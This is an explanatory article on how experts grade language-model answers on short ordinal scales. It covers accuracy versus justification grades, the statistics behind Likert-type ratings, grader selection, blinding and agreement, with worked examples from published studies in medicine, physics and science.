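# Expert grading of language-model answers on five-point scales: scientific accuracy, reasoning and agreement between graders

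## What is expert grading on a five-point scale?

Expert grading is a method for evaluating language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who know a subject, called graders, read a model's answers about it and score each answer on a short ordered scale, usually from 1 to 5. Scientists and clinicians use the method for questions that need at least a paragraph of explanation, such as why a drug interacts with a food or what a set of measurements implies. An accuracy grade is a score for how correct the content is, and a justification grade is a score for how well the stated reasons support the answer. Published studies also refer to graders as raters, evaluators or annotators.

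### Why free text needs human graders

A computer can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing each chosen letter with an answer key, and a calculation by checking the final number. Explanations are harder to mark because they have no such key. For example, a good explanation of why grapefruit juice raises the blood level of some statins, a family of cholesterol-lowering drugs, would say that the juice blocks an enzyme in the gut wall that normally breaks down part of each dose, so more of the drug reaches the blood. This could be written correctly in a great many ways, and many other versions would be slightly wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which presents a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on Colombian law, notes that free-text legal answers also have no single "right string" for a program to look for.

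The usual substitute for a key is a reference answer, which experts write or approve. A program can then count how many words and short runs of words a model's answer shares with the reference. The two best-known measures of this kind are BLEU, which comes from machine translation, and ROUGE, which comes from text summarisation, according to *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026). They cost little to run and give the same result every time, but shared wording is an unreliable sign of shared meaning. Changing "blocks" to "activates" in the grapefruit answer would make it false, though every other word would still match. A pharmacologist who wrote of "inhibited intestinal metabolism" would be right but match almost nothing. *SC-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in single-cell biology, gives the example of "CD8 T cell, NK cell, B cell", which can score highly against the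 reference "T cell" although it is biologically incorrect.

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, compared overlap scores with experts' scores on long answers to questions about business decisions. The correlation was 0.27 for BLEU and 0.37 for ROUGE, where 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Long scientific explanations pose the same difficulty as business advice, because a question can have many good answers in different words. For short factual answers, *CUS-QA* (2025) found correlations above 0.85 between overlap measures and human judgement when it compared whole systems, but the automatic measures did less well at judging single answers. Its questions test local knowledge, and their answers contain many names.

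Some researchers therefore report overlap scores only as a supplement. The Colombian law benchmark and *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026) both take their main score from a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. They do so largely because expert grading is expensive. The Colombian benchmark collected about 11,000 free-text answers from 15 models, far more than a panel of lawyers could read. But researchers still need to check how well the model judge grades, and the obvious way is to compare its scores with those of human experts.

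### One grading task from start to finish

Suppose a hospital pharmacist wants to know how well two language models, A and B, answer questions like the one about grapefruit, and puts that question to both. Model A replies that the juice blocks the enzyme CYP3A4 in the gut wall, so more of the drug reaches the blood, and that this happens with simvastatin, atorvastatin and pravastatin. The answer is right except for pravastatin, which the body clears mostly by other routes, so grapefruit has little effect on it.

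The pharmacist now recruits three pharmacologists as graders and may give them a reference answer. A reference gives all three the same standard to judge against, and it may help a grader who is rusty on pravastatin catch the error. Without one, each grader relies on what they know. Reference answers can also be graded themselves. In EuroExec, the experts who had written the questions also wrote ideal answers to 33 of them, and other experts graded these blind, as though they came from a seventh model.

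The graders also need to know what each number means. The written description of a scale point is its anchor. For *Protein as a Second Language for LLMs* (2025), five graders with at least two years of research experience in biology scored answers about proteins from 0 to 5. A zero meant that the text was unreadable. The remaining points make a typical five-point accuracy scale:

| Score | Label | Anchor, in paraphrase |
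|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inaccurate | Readable, but entirely wrong and without useful information |
| 2 | Partially informative | Of some value, but factually poor |
| 3 | Moderately accurate | About half right, with several errors |
| 4 | Mostly accurate | Almost entirely right, with only minor errors or omissions |
| 5 | Completely correct | No mistakes |

Anchors can be much less detailed than this. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) had reviewers rate the scientific accuracy of responses about life-cycle assessment, the study of a product's environmental impact from raw material to disposal. The scale ran from 1 to 4, with the anchors "poor", "average", "good" and "expert / better than human". The researchers chose an even number of points so that reviewers could not give a middle score. Each reviewer still had to decide what "average" meant for this kind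 of answer, and two reviewers could easily disagree.

Back at the hospital, the three pharmacologists read model A's answer, each working alone, because a panel that confers first produces something closer to one opinion than to three. Two of them regard the slip about pravastatin as a minor error and give a 4. The third thinks that naming the wrong drug in an answer about drug safety is more than minor, and gives a 3. Nobody has misread the scale. The word "minor" leaves room for judgement, and careful anchors can narrow that room without closing it. The pharmacist adds a second question, why penicillin does not cure influenza, and collects the grades:

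| Answer | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grapefruit question, model A | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Grapefruit question, model B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Penicillin question, model A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Penicillin question, model B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Published studies compute their medians, box plots and agreement statistics from a longer table of the same shape. In EuroExec the table covers 413 questions and six models, with two graders for each answer. The answers averaged about 7,500 words, and the experts filled in a checklist and a ranking as well as giving 1-to-5 scores, so evaluating the six answers to one question took around five hours. The full evaluation took more than 4,000 hours.

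### Likert items and Likert scales

Papers commonly, if loosely, describe grades like these as scores on a "Likert scale". The American social scientist Rensis Likert introduced the method in 1932, in a doctoral thesis on measuring attitudes. *Likert-Type Scale* (2025), an encyclopedia entry, says it simplified Thurstone scaling, an earlier technique in which experts first had to assign a scale value to every statement in a questionnaire. Likert dropped that step and had respondents mark how far they agreed with each statement, typically on five points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researcher then turned each reply into a number and added the numbers up.

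A Likert item is one statement with its row of options. A Likert scale is the whole set of items, together with the total score they yield. Ferrando, Morales-Vives and colleagues (2025) stress in *Likert Scales* that neither a single item nor its response format is a Likert scale. The distinction matters because an odd phrase or a moment's inattention may distort a person's reply to one statement, but such errors partly cancel out over eight or ten statements. When each grader gives an answer only one accuracy grade, errors can cancel out only across graders.

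The accuracy grade also differs from Likert's items in what it measures. Likert's questionnaires measured the people who filled them in. If one respondent marks 2 and another marks 5 beside a statement about trade unions, the difference is the finding, because it shows that they hold different attitudes. An accuracy grade is meant to measure the answer, so when two pharmacologists give the same answer a 2 and a 5, the gap is mostly a nuisance. It means that a grader has made a mistake, the anchors are unclear, or the field itself is divided. The midpoint also differs, since a 3 on an agreement scale means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, whereas a 3 on the protein scale above means that about half of the answer is right. An accuracy grade is therefore strictly a rating in the format of a Likert item, not a measure of attitude, although a grader's attitude to AI may well affect it.

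### What kind of number is a grade?

How the digits 1 to 5 can sensibly be used depends on how they were assigned, even though they look like ordinary numbers. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales into four levels that researchers still use. Each level in the table permits all the operations that the levels above it permit, and adds more.

| Level | What the numbers record | Example | What it permits |
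|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Identity only | Numbers on football players | Counting cases; finding the most common value, where several cases share a number |
| Ordinal | Order | Hardness of minerals | Median and percentiles |
| Interval | Order and equal steps, with an arbitrary zero | Temperature in Centigrade | Comparing differences; mean and standard deviation |
| Ratio | Equal steps from a true zero | Length | Statements such as "twice as long" |

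Stevens considered a statistic appropriate for a level of measurement if it remains valid under every relabelling that preserves the scale's information. An ordinal scale records only order, so relabelling the grades 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 loses no information. The median grade of a set of answers would still fall at the same anchor, but the mean could move to a different place among the answers because it depends on the distances between the labels.

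Accuracy grades are ordinal. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Ferrando and colleagues describe a model of Likert items in which thresholds divide a continuous underlying quantity, and the respondent's choice of category shows which two thresholds the quantity lies between. For an accuracy grade, the quantity would be correctness, from entirely wrong to entirely right, and five categories would need four thresholds. If the thresholds are evenly spaced, the grades behave almost like an interval scale. If they are bunched at one end, the grades keep their order but the distances between them become misleading. On the protein scale, the stretch from "half right" to "almost entirely right" is probably much wider than the stretch from there to "no mistakes". Researchers still average such grades, a practice that Stevens called "illegal"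 but often fruitful. Statisticians such as Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, have criticised Stevens's four levels of measurement.

### Reliability, validity and discrimination

Expert grades can be judged on their reliability, validity and discrimination, and they can be good in one respect but useless in another. Grades are reliable if another qualified grader, or the same grader a month later, would give the same answer the same score. They are valid if they measure what the researcher wants to measure, in this case correctness. Discrimination is how well the grades distinguish a good model from a better one.

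The hospital's graders look fairly reliable, since they gave identical scores to three answers and came within a point of each other on the fourth. But counting matching scores overstates the reliability of a panel that gives nearly everything a 5, so researchers prefer agreement statistics that allow for chance.

Graders can agree perfectly and still be wrong. In 1950, every member of a panel of geneticists would very probably have given a 5 to the answer "A human body cell has 48 chromosomes", but the correct number is 46. *History and evolution of cytogenetics* reports that at least 40 studies over 33 years had confirmed the figure of 48 before Tjio and Levan corrected it in 1956. Graders who trained on the same textbooks can share the same mistake, and an agreement statistic cannot detect it.

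Validity therefore needs its own evidence. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies ideas from the social sciences to the evaluation of language models and describes several forms this evidence can take. Content validity requires the grade to cover every relevant aspect of what it measures. An accuracy grade would lack content validity if graders marked down false statements but overlooked a dangerous omission. Convergent validity requires the grade to agree with other measures of the same thing, such as the result of an experiment that settles the question. Reliability still matters for validity, because when grades for the same answer vary widely, most of them must be wrong.

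Discrimination depends on the questions as much as on the graders. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines it as a test item's ability to distinguish between test takers, typically because the item's difficulty lies between their abilities. The grapefruit question distinguished between the models because model B could answer it fully and model A could not. The penicillin question was too easy for both. Each model correctly explained that penicillin attacks the cell walls of bacteria and that viruses have no cell walls, so all six grades were deservedly 5. A pharmacist who used only questions of this kind would learn that both models can answer them, but not which model to choose.

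## What do accuracy scales and justification scales measure?

A grade measures whatever its anchors describe, which may not be what the name of the scale suggests. Suppose the hospital pharmacist collects three more answers about grapefruit and statins. One contains a factual mistake, one is true but only a sentence long, and one is true and detailed but gives no reasons. On a scale labelled "accuracy", a grader might give any of them a 3, depending on whether the anchors describe errors, completeness or reasoning. Someone who read that a model averaged 3 for accuracy could not tell which fault the graders had found.

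### Published scales side by side

Researchers tend to write new anchors for each study, to suit the kind of answer they are grading. Yang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Open-domain Scientific Hypotheses Discovery*, asked three doctoral students to grade social-science hypotheses that GPT-3.5 had generated from news reports and other web pages. The researchers called their accuracy scale "validness". Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, collected grades for solutions to statistics problems. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning*, had a physicist score the "logicality" of 200 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by a model. The table shows these scales alongside the one from *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, which reviewers used twice for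 each answer, once for accuracy and once for explanation.

| Source | What graders score | Highest anchor | A middle anchor | Lowest anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Validness, 1 to 5 | Completely reflects reality | At least one moderate conflict with reality, or several minor ones | Completely violates reality |
| *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* | Accuracy and explanation, each 1 to 4 | Expert / better than human | Average (2) or good (3) | Poor |
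| Nagarkar and colleagues | Correctness, explanation and reasoning, each 0 to 5 | Accurate, complete and well-reasoned | Partial understanding or logical gaps | Fully incorrect or unrelated |
| Yu and colleagues | Logicality, 1 to 10 | Correct physics, in tightly connected steps that lead clearly to the answer | Mostly reasonable, with noticeable inaccuracies or incomplete justifications | Several critical errors; disconnected or contradictory steps |

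The validness scale comes closest to measuring one thing. Each step down means more or worse conflicts with reality. A 4 allows one or two minor conflicts that are easy to fix, and a 2 means a major conflict, or a hypothesis that holds only in rare, unstated circumstances. Graders still have to weigh errors against each other, since one moderate conflict lowers the score as much as several minor ones. But with this wording, the hospital's three pharmacologists would at least have seen that they disagreed about whether the slip about pravastatin was minor or moderate.

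If a scale counts only errors, the safest way to score well is to claim very little. One hypothesis in the study was that companies that prioritise understanding their customers make higher profits than those that do not. It got 4 for validness but only 1.5 for novelty, which had its own scale. A more ambitious hypothesis, about how the empathy of leaders affects employees in start-ups, got 3.5 for validness and 3 for novelty. The students also graded helpfulness, and the top grade required a hypothesis to be novel, valid, clear and specific enough to publish as it stands. The customer hypothesis got 2 for helpfulness, but that grade alone does not show which of these qualities it lacked. When a hypothesis is new, validness is a weak measure of accuracy, because nobody has tested the claim yet and graders can judge only how plausible it looks.

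The life-cycle-assessment anchors are general enough to fit almost any quality, so the same four could serve for both accuracy and explanation. The top anchor is ambiguous, however, because "expert" and "better than human" are different standards. If a model correctly defines a term in one sentence, an expert would write much the same, and no answer could be more accurate. One reviewer might therefore give it a 4, while another, looking for something beyond human ability, might give it a 3. The scale's even number of points rules out a middle score but does not clarify what a 4 means. Only one of the study's 22 mean scores, two for each of 11 models, was above 3. The models may have deserved these scores, or the top anchor may have discouraged reviewers from giving a 4.

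The same reviewers also answered a yes-or-no question about whether each response contained inaccurate or misleading information, and answered yes for 37% of responses. This question did not isolate accuracy either, since feedback from a trial run showed that reviewers might class an accurate answer as misleading because of its explanation or formatting.

Nagarkar and colleagues defined correctness, explanation and reasoning separately but used one set of anchors for all three, which blurs the distinctions. A solution that reaches the right probability but skips a step deserves a 5 for correctness, defined as matching the reference solution, but the phrase "logical gaps" in the anchors suggests a 3. The overall score is a weighted average of correctness (40%), explanation (35%) and reasoning (25%). A solution that scores 2 for correctness and 5 for the other two would therefore get 3.8, which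 is in the band for work that is "mostly correct with only minor issues".

Graders who use the physics rubric consider whether the claims and formulas are correct, whether the steps form a coherent chain, and whether the reasoning makes steady progress instead of going in circles, then give one overall score. A derivation that misapplies a formula and a correct one that wanders could therefore both get a 6. The ten points share five anchors, one for each pair, so nothing in the rubric separates a 7 from an 8. The score is supposed to be for reasoning, but it also partly measures accuracy, because graders see the correct final answer and several anchors refer to it. At 1 or 2, for instance, the reasoning does not come meaningfully close to that answer.

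A mixed scale can suit a reader who needs only an overall verdict, such as a teacher choosing which of two solutions to hand out, but it is less useful for finding out what went wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, had three graders score accuracy and logic separately. The graders scored answers to patients' questions about visual field defects, the gaps in vision that strokes and brain tumours can cause. They based accuracy only on whether the medical information was correct, ignoring its language and organisation. They based logic on whether the reasons, conditions and conclusions supported one another, and a low score for one quality did not automatically lower the other.

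### What a justification grade adds

The logic score measures how well an answer is justified, so a wrong answer can still score high. Someone who needs only the answer and can reliably check it may not care about the reasons. The reasons matter more to anyone who will apply them to another case, or who has no reference answer and must decide whether to believe the model.

Right and wrong answers can each come with good or bad reasons, which makes four combinations. An example question is how many chromosomes a human sperm cell has. The correct answer is 23, because body cells have 46 and the cell division that produces sperm halves the number.

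| | Reasons support the answer | Reasons do not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | "23, because body cells have 46 and the division that produces sperm halves the number." | "23, because a sperm cell is too small to hold all 46." |
| **Wrong answer** | "24, because body cells have 48 and the division that produces sperm halves the number." | "46, because the child will need 46." |

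If the accuracy grade covered only the number, both answers in the top row would get full marks. But a lack of space would not explain why the number is exactly half, and the same reasoning would give the wrong number for an egg. An egg is one of the largest cells in the human body, so a model that reasoned from size would expect it to hold all 46 chromosomes, but it also has 23.

The answer that a human sperm cell has 24 chromosomes is wrong only because it relies on the old count of 48 in a body cell. Correcting that count gives 23 by the same reasoning. The answer of 46 starts from the true fact that the child will need 46 chromosomes, but it ignores the half that comes from the egg. Both answers would get the same accuracy grade, even though only the second has faulty reasoning.

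Nagarkar and colleagues describe a case in which a model's answer and reasoning were both bad. A gambler starts with $50, wins or loses $1 on each toss of a fair coin, and stops at $0 or $200. The chance of reaching $200 is 0.25. The model grouped the gambler's money into steps of $50, which can work, but then calculated a long-run distribution over the possible amounts, which has no bearing on whether the gambler reaches $200 before $0. Its probabilities added up to 0.9 instead of 1, and its answer was about 0.05. The solution still looked competent, with defined states, a matrix and an equation. A model judge gave it 3.5 out of 5 each for correctness, explanation and reasoning. Human graders can show a similar halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the grade for a specific quality.

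Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. The argument behind the answer of 24 is valid but not sound. It could earn a 5 for justification under the definition of logic that Li and colleagues used, but it would score lower on the scale used by Yu and colleagues, who told graders to take marks off for factual mistakes. A researcher who wants the justification grade to add something to the accuracy grade has a reason to prefer validity. If one false fact lowers both grades, they will be correlated partly because the same mistake is counted twice.

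### Evidence that the two grades diverge

Li and colleagues put 30 questions to each of five models in August 2026. The graders' scores for accuracy and logic had these medians:

| Model | Accuracy | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.83 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.17 | 4.00 |

The models differed significantly in accuracy (P < 0.001) but not in logic (P = 0.247). Across all 150 answers, the correlation between the two grades was only 0.288. The graders agreed well on both qualities, so careless grading probably does not explain the weak correlation. It may be weak partly because most logic scores lay between 4 and 5, which left little room for variation. The two models with the lowest accuracy also had the lowest median logic scores, so a larger study might find a real difference in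 logic.

Further training can raise a model's correctness grade while barely changing its explanation grade. Nagarkar and colleagues tested a LLaMA model on 50 questions before and after training it further on statistics textbooks. Its mean correctness rose from 2.51 to 3.40, while its explanation grade rose only from 3.56 to 3.65. The weighted average rose from 3.13 to 3.57, but that figure alone doesn't show that about four-fifths of the rise came from correctness. Before the training, the model explained its solutions much better than it solved the problems. All five models in the study, counting the versions before and after training separately, scored lower for correctness than for either explanation or reasoning.

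In life-cycle assessment the pattern was weaker. Seven of the 11 models scored higher for explanation than for accuracy. Gemma 3 had the largest gap, with 2.67 for explanation and 2.11 for accuracy, but the study had only 168 reviews, so the gap could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest explanation score, 2.13. The researchers attributed this to their survey, which confused reviewers by showing the model's working and final answer as one continuous text. A justification grade can therefore depend on how the reasons are presented as well as on their quality.

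Sometimes a low justification grade means that reasons are missing. Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints*, had the model DeepSeek-V3 write hints for students who were partway through a proof in formal logic. Two experts graded a sample of the hints from 1 to 4 on several qualities:

| Quality | What the hint should do | Mean grade |
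|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Follow the tutoring program's rules and fit the student's progress so far | 3.90 |
| Clarity | Be clear and leave out irrelevant detail | 3.09 |
| Justification | Give a reason for the suggested step | 2.24 |
| Subgoaling | Explain how the step will help with the rest of the proof | 1.66 |

A hint can thus follow every rule and still not help the student see why the step is worth taking. The justification scale in this study measures whether the hint gives a reason, and its definition does not mention the reason's quality. In principle, a hint with a bad reason could score higher on it than a correct hint with no reason.

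The consistency grade also did not quite measure accuracy. The tutoring program's built-in logic checker accepted only 75% of the full set of 1,050 hints. It rejected a hint if the step was invalid, if the student had already taken it, or if it relied on statements the student had not yet derived. If the experts graded in whole numbers, a mean of 3.90 implies that at most one grade in ten was below 4. Unless their sample happened to contain few of the rejected hints, the experts must have given some of those hints a 4.

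Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, compared two models on the records of patients with low back pain. They marked each diagnosis right or wrong, and three senior surgeons graded the models' rationales from 1 to 5. When the models had the results of a full questionnaire, DeepSeek V3.2 correctly diagnosed 76.7% of 120 musculoskeletal cases and ChatGPT 5.1 correctly diagnosed 87.5%. Their rationales scored almost the same for groundedness, at 4.88 and 4.87. A rationale is grounded if it relies on facts from the patient's record and invents nothing, so a grounded rationale can still accompany a wrong diagnosis.

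ChatGPT scored higher than DeepSeek for understanding and reasoning, at 4.55 against 4.14, and it also did better on diagnosis. The two rankings may match partly because all five qualities in the study had the same anchors. The anchor for a 5 included high accuracy and no clinically meaningful errors, so a surgeon grading the reasoning also had to consider the facts. The comparison between diagnoses and rationales is also rough, because the surgeons graded the reasons for each model's list of alternative diagnoses and skipped cases that the model had judged not to be musculoskeletal.

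Accuracy and reasoning are related. Yu and colleagues used a program to measure how well models' reasoning matched the essential steps of reference solutions in physics. The reasoning scored 52.3 on average when the final answer was correct and 46.0 when it was wrong. The difference was small but too consistent to be chance. Many wrong answers probably came with reasoning that covered as many essential steps as the reasoning behind correct answers.

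### Stated reasons and the route to the answer

A justification grade applies to the text a model wrote, which may not show how the model reached its answer. Similarly, a mathematician may guess a theorem from a few examples and find the proof months later, and the published proof will not mention the guess.

Yu and colleagues used this gap to make training data. They gave a model a physics question and the essential steps of its solution, and had it write these up as a flowing train of thought. The result reads as though someone were working the problem out, but is about a tenth as long as the reasoning a model produced when it had to find the solution itself. A grader who saw only the shorter text could judge whether its steps followed logically, but could not tell that the model had been given them in advance.

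Prompting models to reason step by step improves their performance. However, Tithi and colleagues note that it remains hard to ensure that this reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer.

A good explanation is still useful to the pharmacist, because anyone with the right training can check whether the explanation about the gut enzyme supports the warning about simvastatin, wherever it came from. But the model may have learned the warning and the explanation separately. If so, a 5 for justification is weak evidence that it will be right about the next drug. The pharmacist could test this by asking about a less familiar drug that the same enzyme breaks down and checking whether the model's answer fits its explanation.

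## Who should grade, and what should the graders see?

Even with clear anchors, grades can mislead if the graders lack the right knowledge or see something that biases them. The hospital pharmacist still has to decide whom to recruit, how many people to ask, and what to show them besides the answers. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed how 71 healthcare studies made these choices. The graders were most often clinicians from a single specialty, in panels of five or fewer, and procedures varied too much to compare easily. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reached a similar conclusion from 142 studies and proposed a standard workflow called QUEST, which some later studies follow.

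### Choosing the panel

Graders need to know the subject well enough to notice errors that sound right. In *Expert evaluation of LLM world models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2026), physicists graded answers about high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures that are cold but unusually high for the effect. One answer cited neutron-scattering experiments as evidence about the symmetry of electron pairing in one of these materials. Neutron scattering does not measure that symmetry, but a physicist from another field might well have missed the error.

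The right expertise also depends on what the grade is for. A pharmacologist can judge whether the grapefruit answer is true, but a nurse may be better at judging whether patients would understand it. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026), 31 clinicians graded summaries of hospital discharge letters. Sixteen were hospital specialists, who know what these letters should contain, and 13 were general practitioners, who depend on the letters once the patient is home.

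Job titles are only a rough guide to who can spot errors. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, suggest screening graders with an "exam set" of items with known answers. The pharmacist could slip in an answer that wrongly says grapefruit juice speeds up the gut enzyme, and see who gives it a high score.

Every grader has blind spots and a personal level of strictness, so a panel needs more than one member. A second grader can reveal these and a larger panel dilutes them, though the number needed for a reliable average depends on how much experts in the field disagree. Extra graders may also know less about the subject. In *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information* (2026), three cardiologists and three students graded each answer about heart failure. The summary statistics pooled their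 scores with those of six model judges, so cardiologists made up only a quarter of the graders behind each average. If only the cardiologists had noticed a dangerous error in an answer, its average could still have been high.

### Hiding names and shuffling answers

Graders who know which model wrote an answer may let the model's reputation affect their scores. Bortoli, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-based chatbot tools are still unreliable*, asked five doctors what they expected before they graded three chatbots' answers about infected joint replacements. Two expected ChatGPT 4.0 to do best, and three expected no difference. With the names hidden, ChatGPT 4.0 averaged 38.7 out of 60 and ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 38.6. If the doctors had seen the names and ChatGPT 4.0 had won, nobody could have told how much of its lead came from their expectations.

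Graders may still recognise a model after its name is removed, because chatbots have habits such as a stock opening or a closing offer of further help. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (2026), a study of answers about bone stress injuries, removed these phrases and the reference lists, and put all the answers into one format. This made the models harder to recognise, but without the reference lists the graders could not check whether the cited sources were real or relevant.

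The order of the answers matters because the first tends to set the standard for the rest, which psychologists call anchoring (unrelated to the anchors of a scale). If model A always comes first, its excellent answers could make model B's look poor every time. Graders also tire and learn as they go. A pharmacologist who had forgotten about pravastatin might miss the error in the first answer, read a correct account in the second, and catch the same error in the third.

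Shuffling spreads these effects over all the models, so they mostly cancel out in a comparison. The order has to change often, because if every grader gets the same random order, the same model still comes first for the whole panel. The heart-failure study used software that drew a new order for each grader on each question. Elangovan and colleagues add that when graders compare two answers labelled "A" and "B", the labels must also change places between questions. Otherwise graders may learn to recognise A as the better model and stop reading closely.

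### Practice grading and reference answers

Practice grading can reveal vague instructions before they affect the results. Elangovan and colleagues recommend three stages. Graders first look for cases that the guidelines do not settle. The researchers then add some of these cases to the guidelines, with the correct grade for each. The real grading begins only after that. Even a question as simple as whether a picture contains a dog can need this procedure, since the guidelines must specify whether a wolf counts.

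The hospital's graders disagreed about whether the pravastatin error was minor. After a practice round, the pharmacist could have added a rule that naming the wrong drug in a safety warning is never a minor error. All three graders would then probably have given a 3. The practice answers should not appear in the study, because the graders will have already discussed them.

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, met the same problem in materials science. Eight graders checked synthesis recipes that a language model had extracted from research papers. Some graders ignored small inconsistencies, such as variations in equipment names, while others took marks off for them. The researchers concluded that their guidelines needed refining. But if guidelines become too long to keep in mind, graders forget or misapply the rules.

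A reference answer protects against gaps in a grader's memory, but any mistake in it is passed on to every grader. It can also lead graders to penalise a correct answer for differing from it. Kim and colleagues partly avoided this problem when they evaluated new recipes proposed by models. Graders scored how closely each recipe matched the published one, and separately whether a laboratory could realistically carry it out. An original recipe could therefore score low for similarity and high for feasibility. Where experts disagree about the answer, a single reference would favour one side, so it may be better to have graders judge whether the model presents the competing views fairly.

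### Grading alone, and grading every model

Graders should score alone first, as the hospital's three did, so that a senior colleague cannot sway the others. Discussion is still useful afterwards. The two pharmacologists who gave model A a 4 might change their minds after hearing why the third gave it a 3, and a grader who had overlooked an error could correct the score.

Some studies settle disagreements between graders to give each answer one final score. In *Can large language models be trusted?* (2026), which tested answers about depression during and after pregnancy, two trained clinicians scored each answer without knowing which model had written it, and a third, senior physician resolved any differences. If a study like this publishes only the final scores, an answer that got a 2 and a 4 may look exactly like one that got two 3s. Readers also can't calculate how well the graders agreed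 or see how often the senior physician's opinion decided the result. Publishing the individual scores as well solves this with almost no extra work.

Each grader should also score every model's answer to a given question. If a strict grader scores model A and a lenient one scores model B, model B will seem better even if the answers are equally good. When both graders score both models, their strictness affects the two equally. This arrangement, called a crossed design, also allows more sensitive statistical tests, but it takes a lot of experts' time because each expert must read several answers to the same question.

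Bortoli and colleagues hid the chatbots' names, shuffled the answers to each question and had all five graders score every answer separately. Agreement was still very poor, with an intraclass correlation of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement. Hiding names and shuffling answers stop particular biases from favouring one model, but they do not give graders a shared idea of what "good" means.

### When the authors are the graders

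In many studies the graders are among the paper's authors, and they may have a stake in the result. Hiding the models' names largely prevents them from favouring one model, provided they cannot recognise its answers. However, graders usually know that all the answers came from AI, so a team that hopes to show how useful chatbots are could grade every model generously, and a sceptical team could grade them all harshly. Blind grading by authors is therefore better evidence about which model did best than about how good any of them was.

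Graders who wrote the questions may also reward answers for resembling the one they had in mind. Outsiders could grade at least a sample to reduce this bias, but in a small field nearly everyone qualified may already be on the research team.

### A study of superconductivity

The superconductivity study was of this kind, and Guo and colleagues argue that only a few people in the world could have done the grading. It concerned cuprates, copper compounds that superconduct at temperatures up to about −140 °C. Physicists have disagreed for decades about why they do. A chatbot that presents one theory as settled would mislead a student, even if each sentence had support somewhere in the literature.

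Twelve experts chose 15 review articles, from which the team built a library of 1,726 papers. The experts also wrote 67 questions, some with numerical answers and others about the evidence for a disputed theory. Six systems answered them. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini could search the web. The other two used the library. One was NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions from documents the user supplies, and the team built the other.

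The experts did not know which system had written which answer. They graded on a scale of 0 ("bad"), 1 ("ok") or 2 ("good"). Nine experts graded the text for balance, factual comprehensiveness, succinctness and supporting evidence, and two graded the relevance of any images. None of the four text scales measured accuracy alone, so a false statement could lower the grade for comprehensiveness, for evidence, or for neither.

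Each of the nine experts graded only some of the questions. The team kept a grade only if the same expert had graded that quality for all six systems' answers to the question. This discarded some of the experts' work, but it prevented a strict expert from lowering one system's scores more than another's.

The researchers compared the systems in pairs with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks two systems' grades together and checks whether one system's grades tend to rank higher than chance would explain. The test uses only the order of the grades, so it suits a scale whose steps may be unequal. But it treats the two sets of grades as independent, even though the same experts graded both.

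NotebookLM scored significantly higher than all five other systems for balance, comprehensiveness and evidence. Its lead was clearest for balance, where every p-value was below 0.001, and much less certain over Gemini for comprehensiveness (p = 0.033). According to one account of the study, NotebookLM also had a slight advantage for succinctness, but in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, Venugopalan and Kim (2026), who were both on the research team, call it the least succinct of the six.

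Guo and colleagues conclude that answers improve when a system draws on a curated library, but their support for this comes mostly from NotebookLM. The team's own system used the same library, yet on comprehensiveness it did not differ significantly from any of the four web systems. In the scores for evidence, the p-values imply that it did worse than ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini, and better only than Claude. The researchers attribute its weaker text to a simpler method of finding relevant passages.

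The researchers had also instructed NotebookLM to summarise the major points of view, and they do not report giving the web systems the same instruction. Its lead in balance may therefore come partly from the prompt as well as from the library. The prompt may also have weakened the blinding, because NotebookLM set out its answers under headings such as "Perspective 1". One answer mentioned that the system had received only excerpts of its sources. An expert who had used NotebookLM could probably have recognised it.

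The systems wrote their answers in December 2024, and the experts graded them in early 2025. Guo and colleagues say that the evaluation "is not up to date". Before the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, some of the experts had noticed that newer models wrote better text, though the team had the impression that these models still could not find the right figures. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current models.

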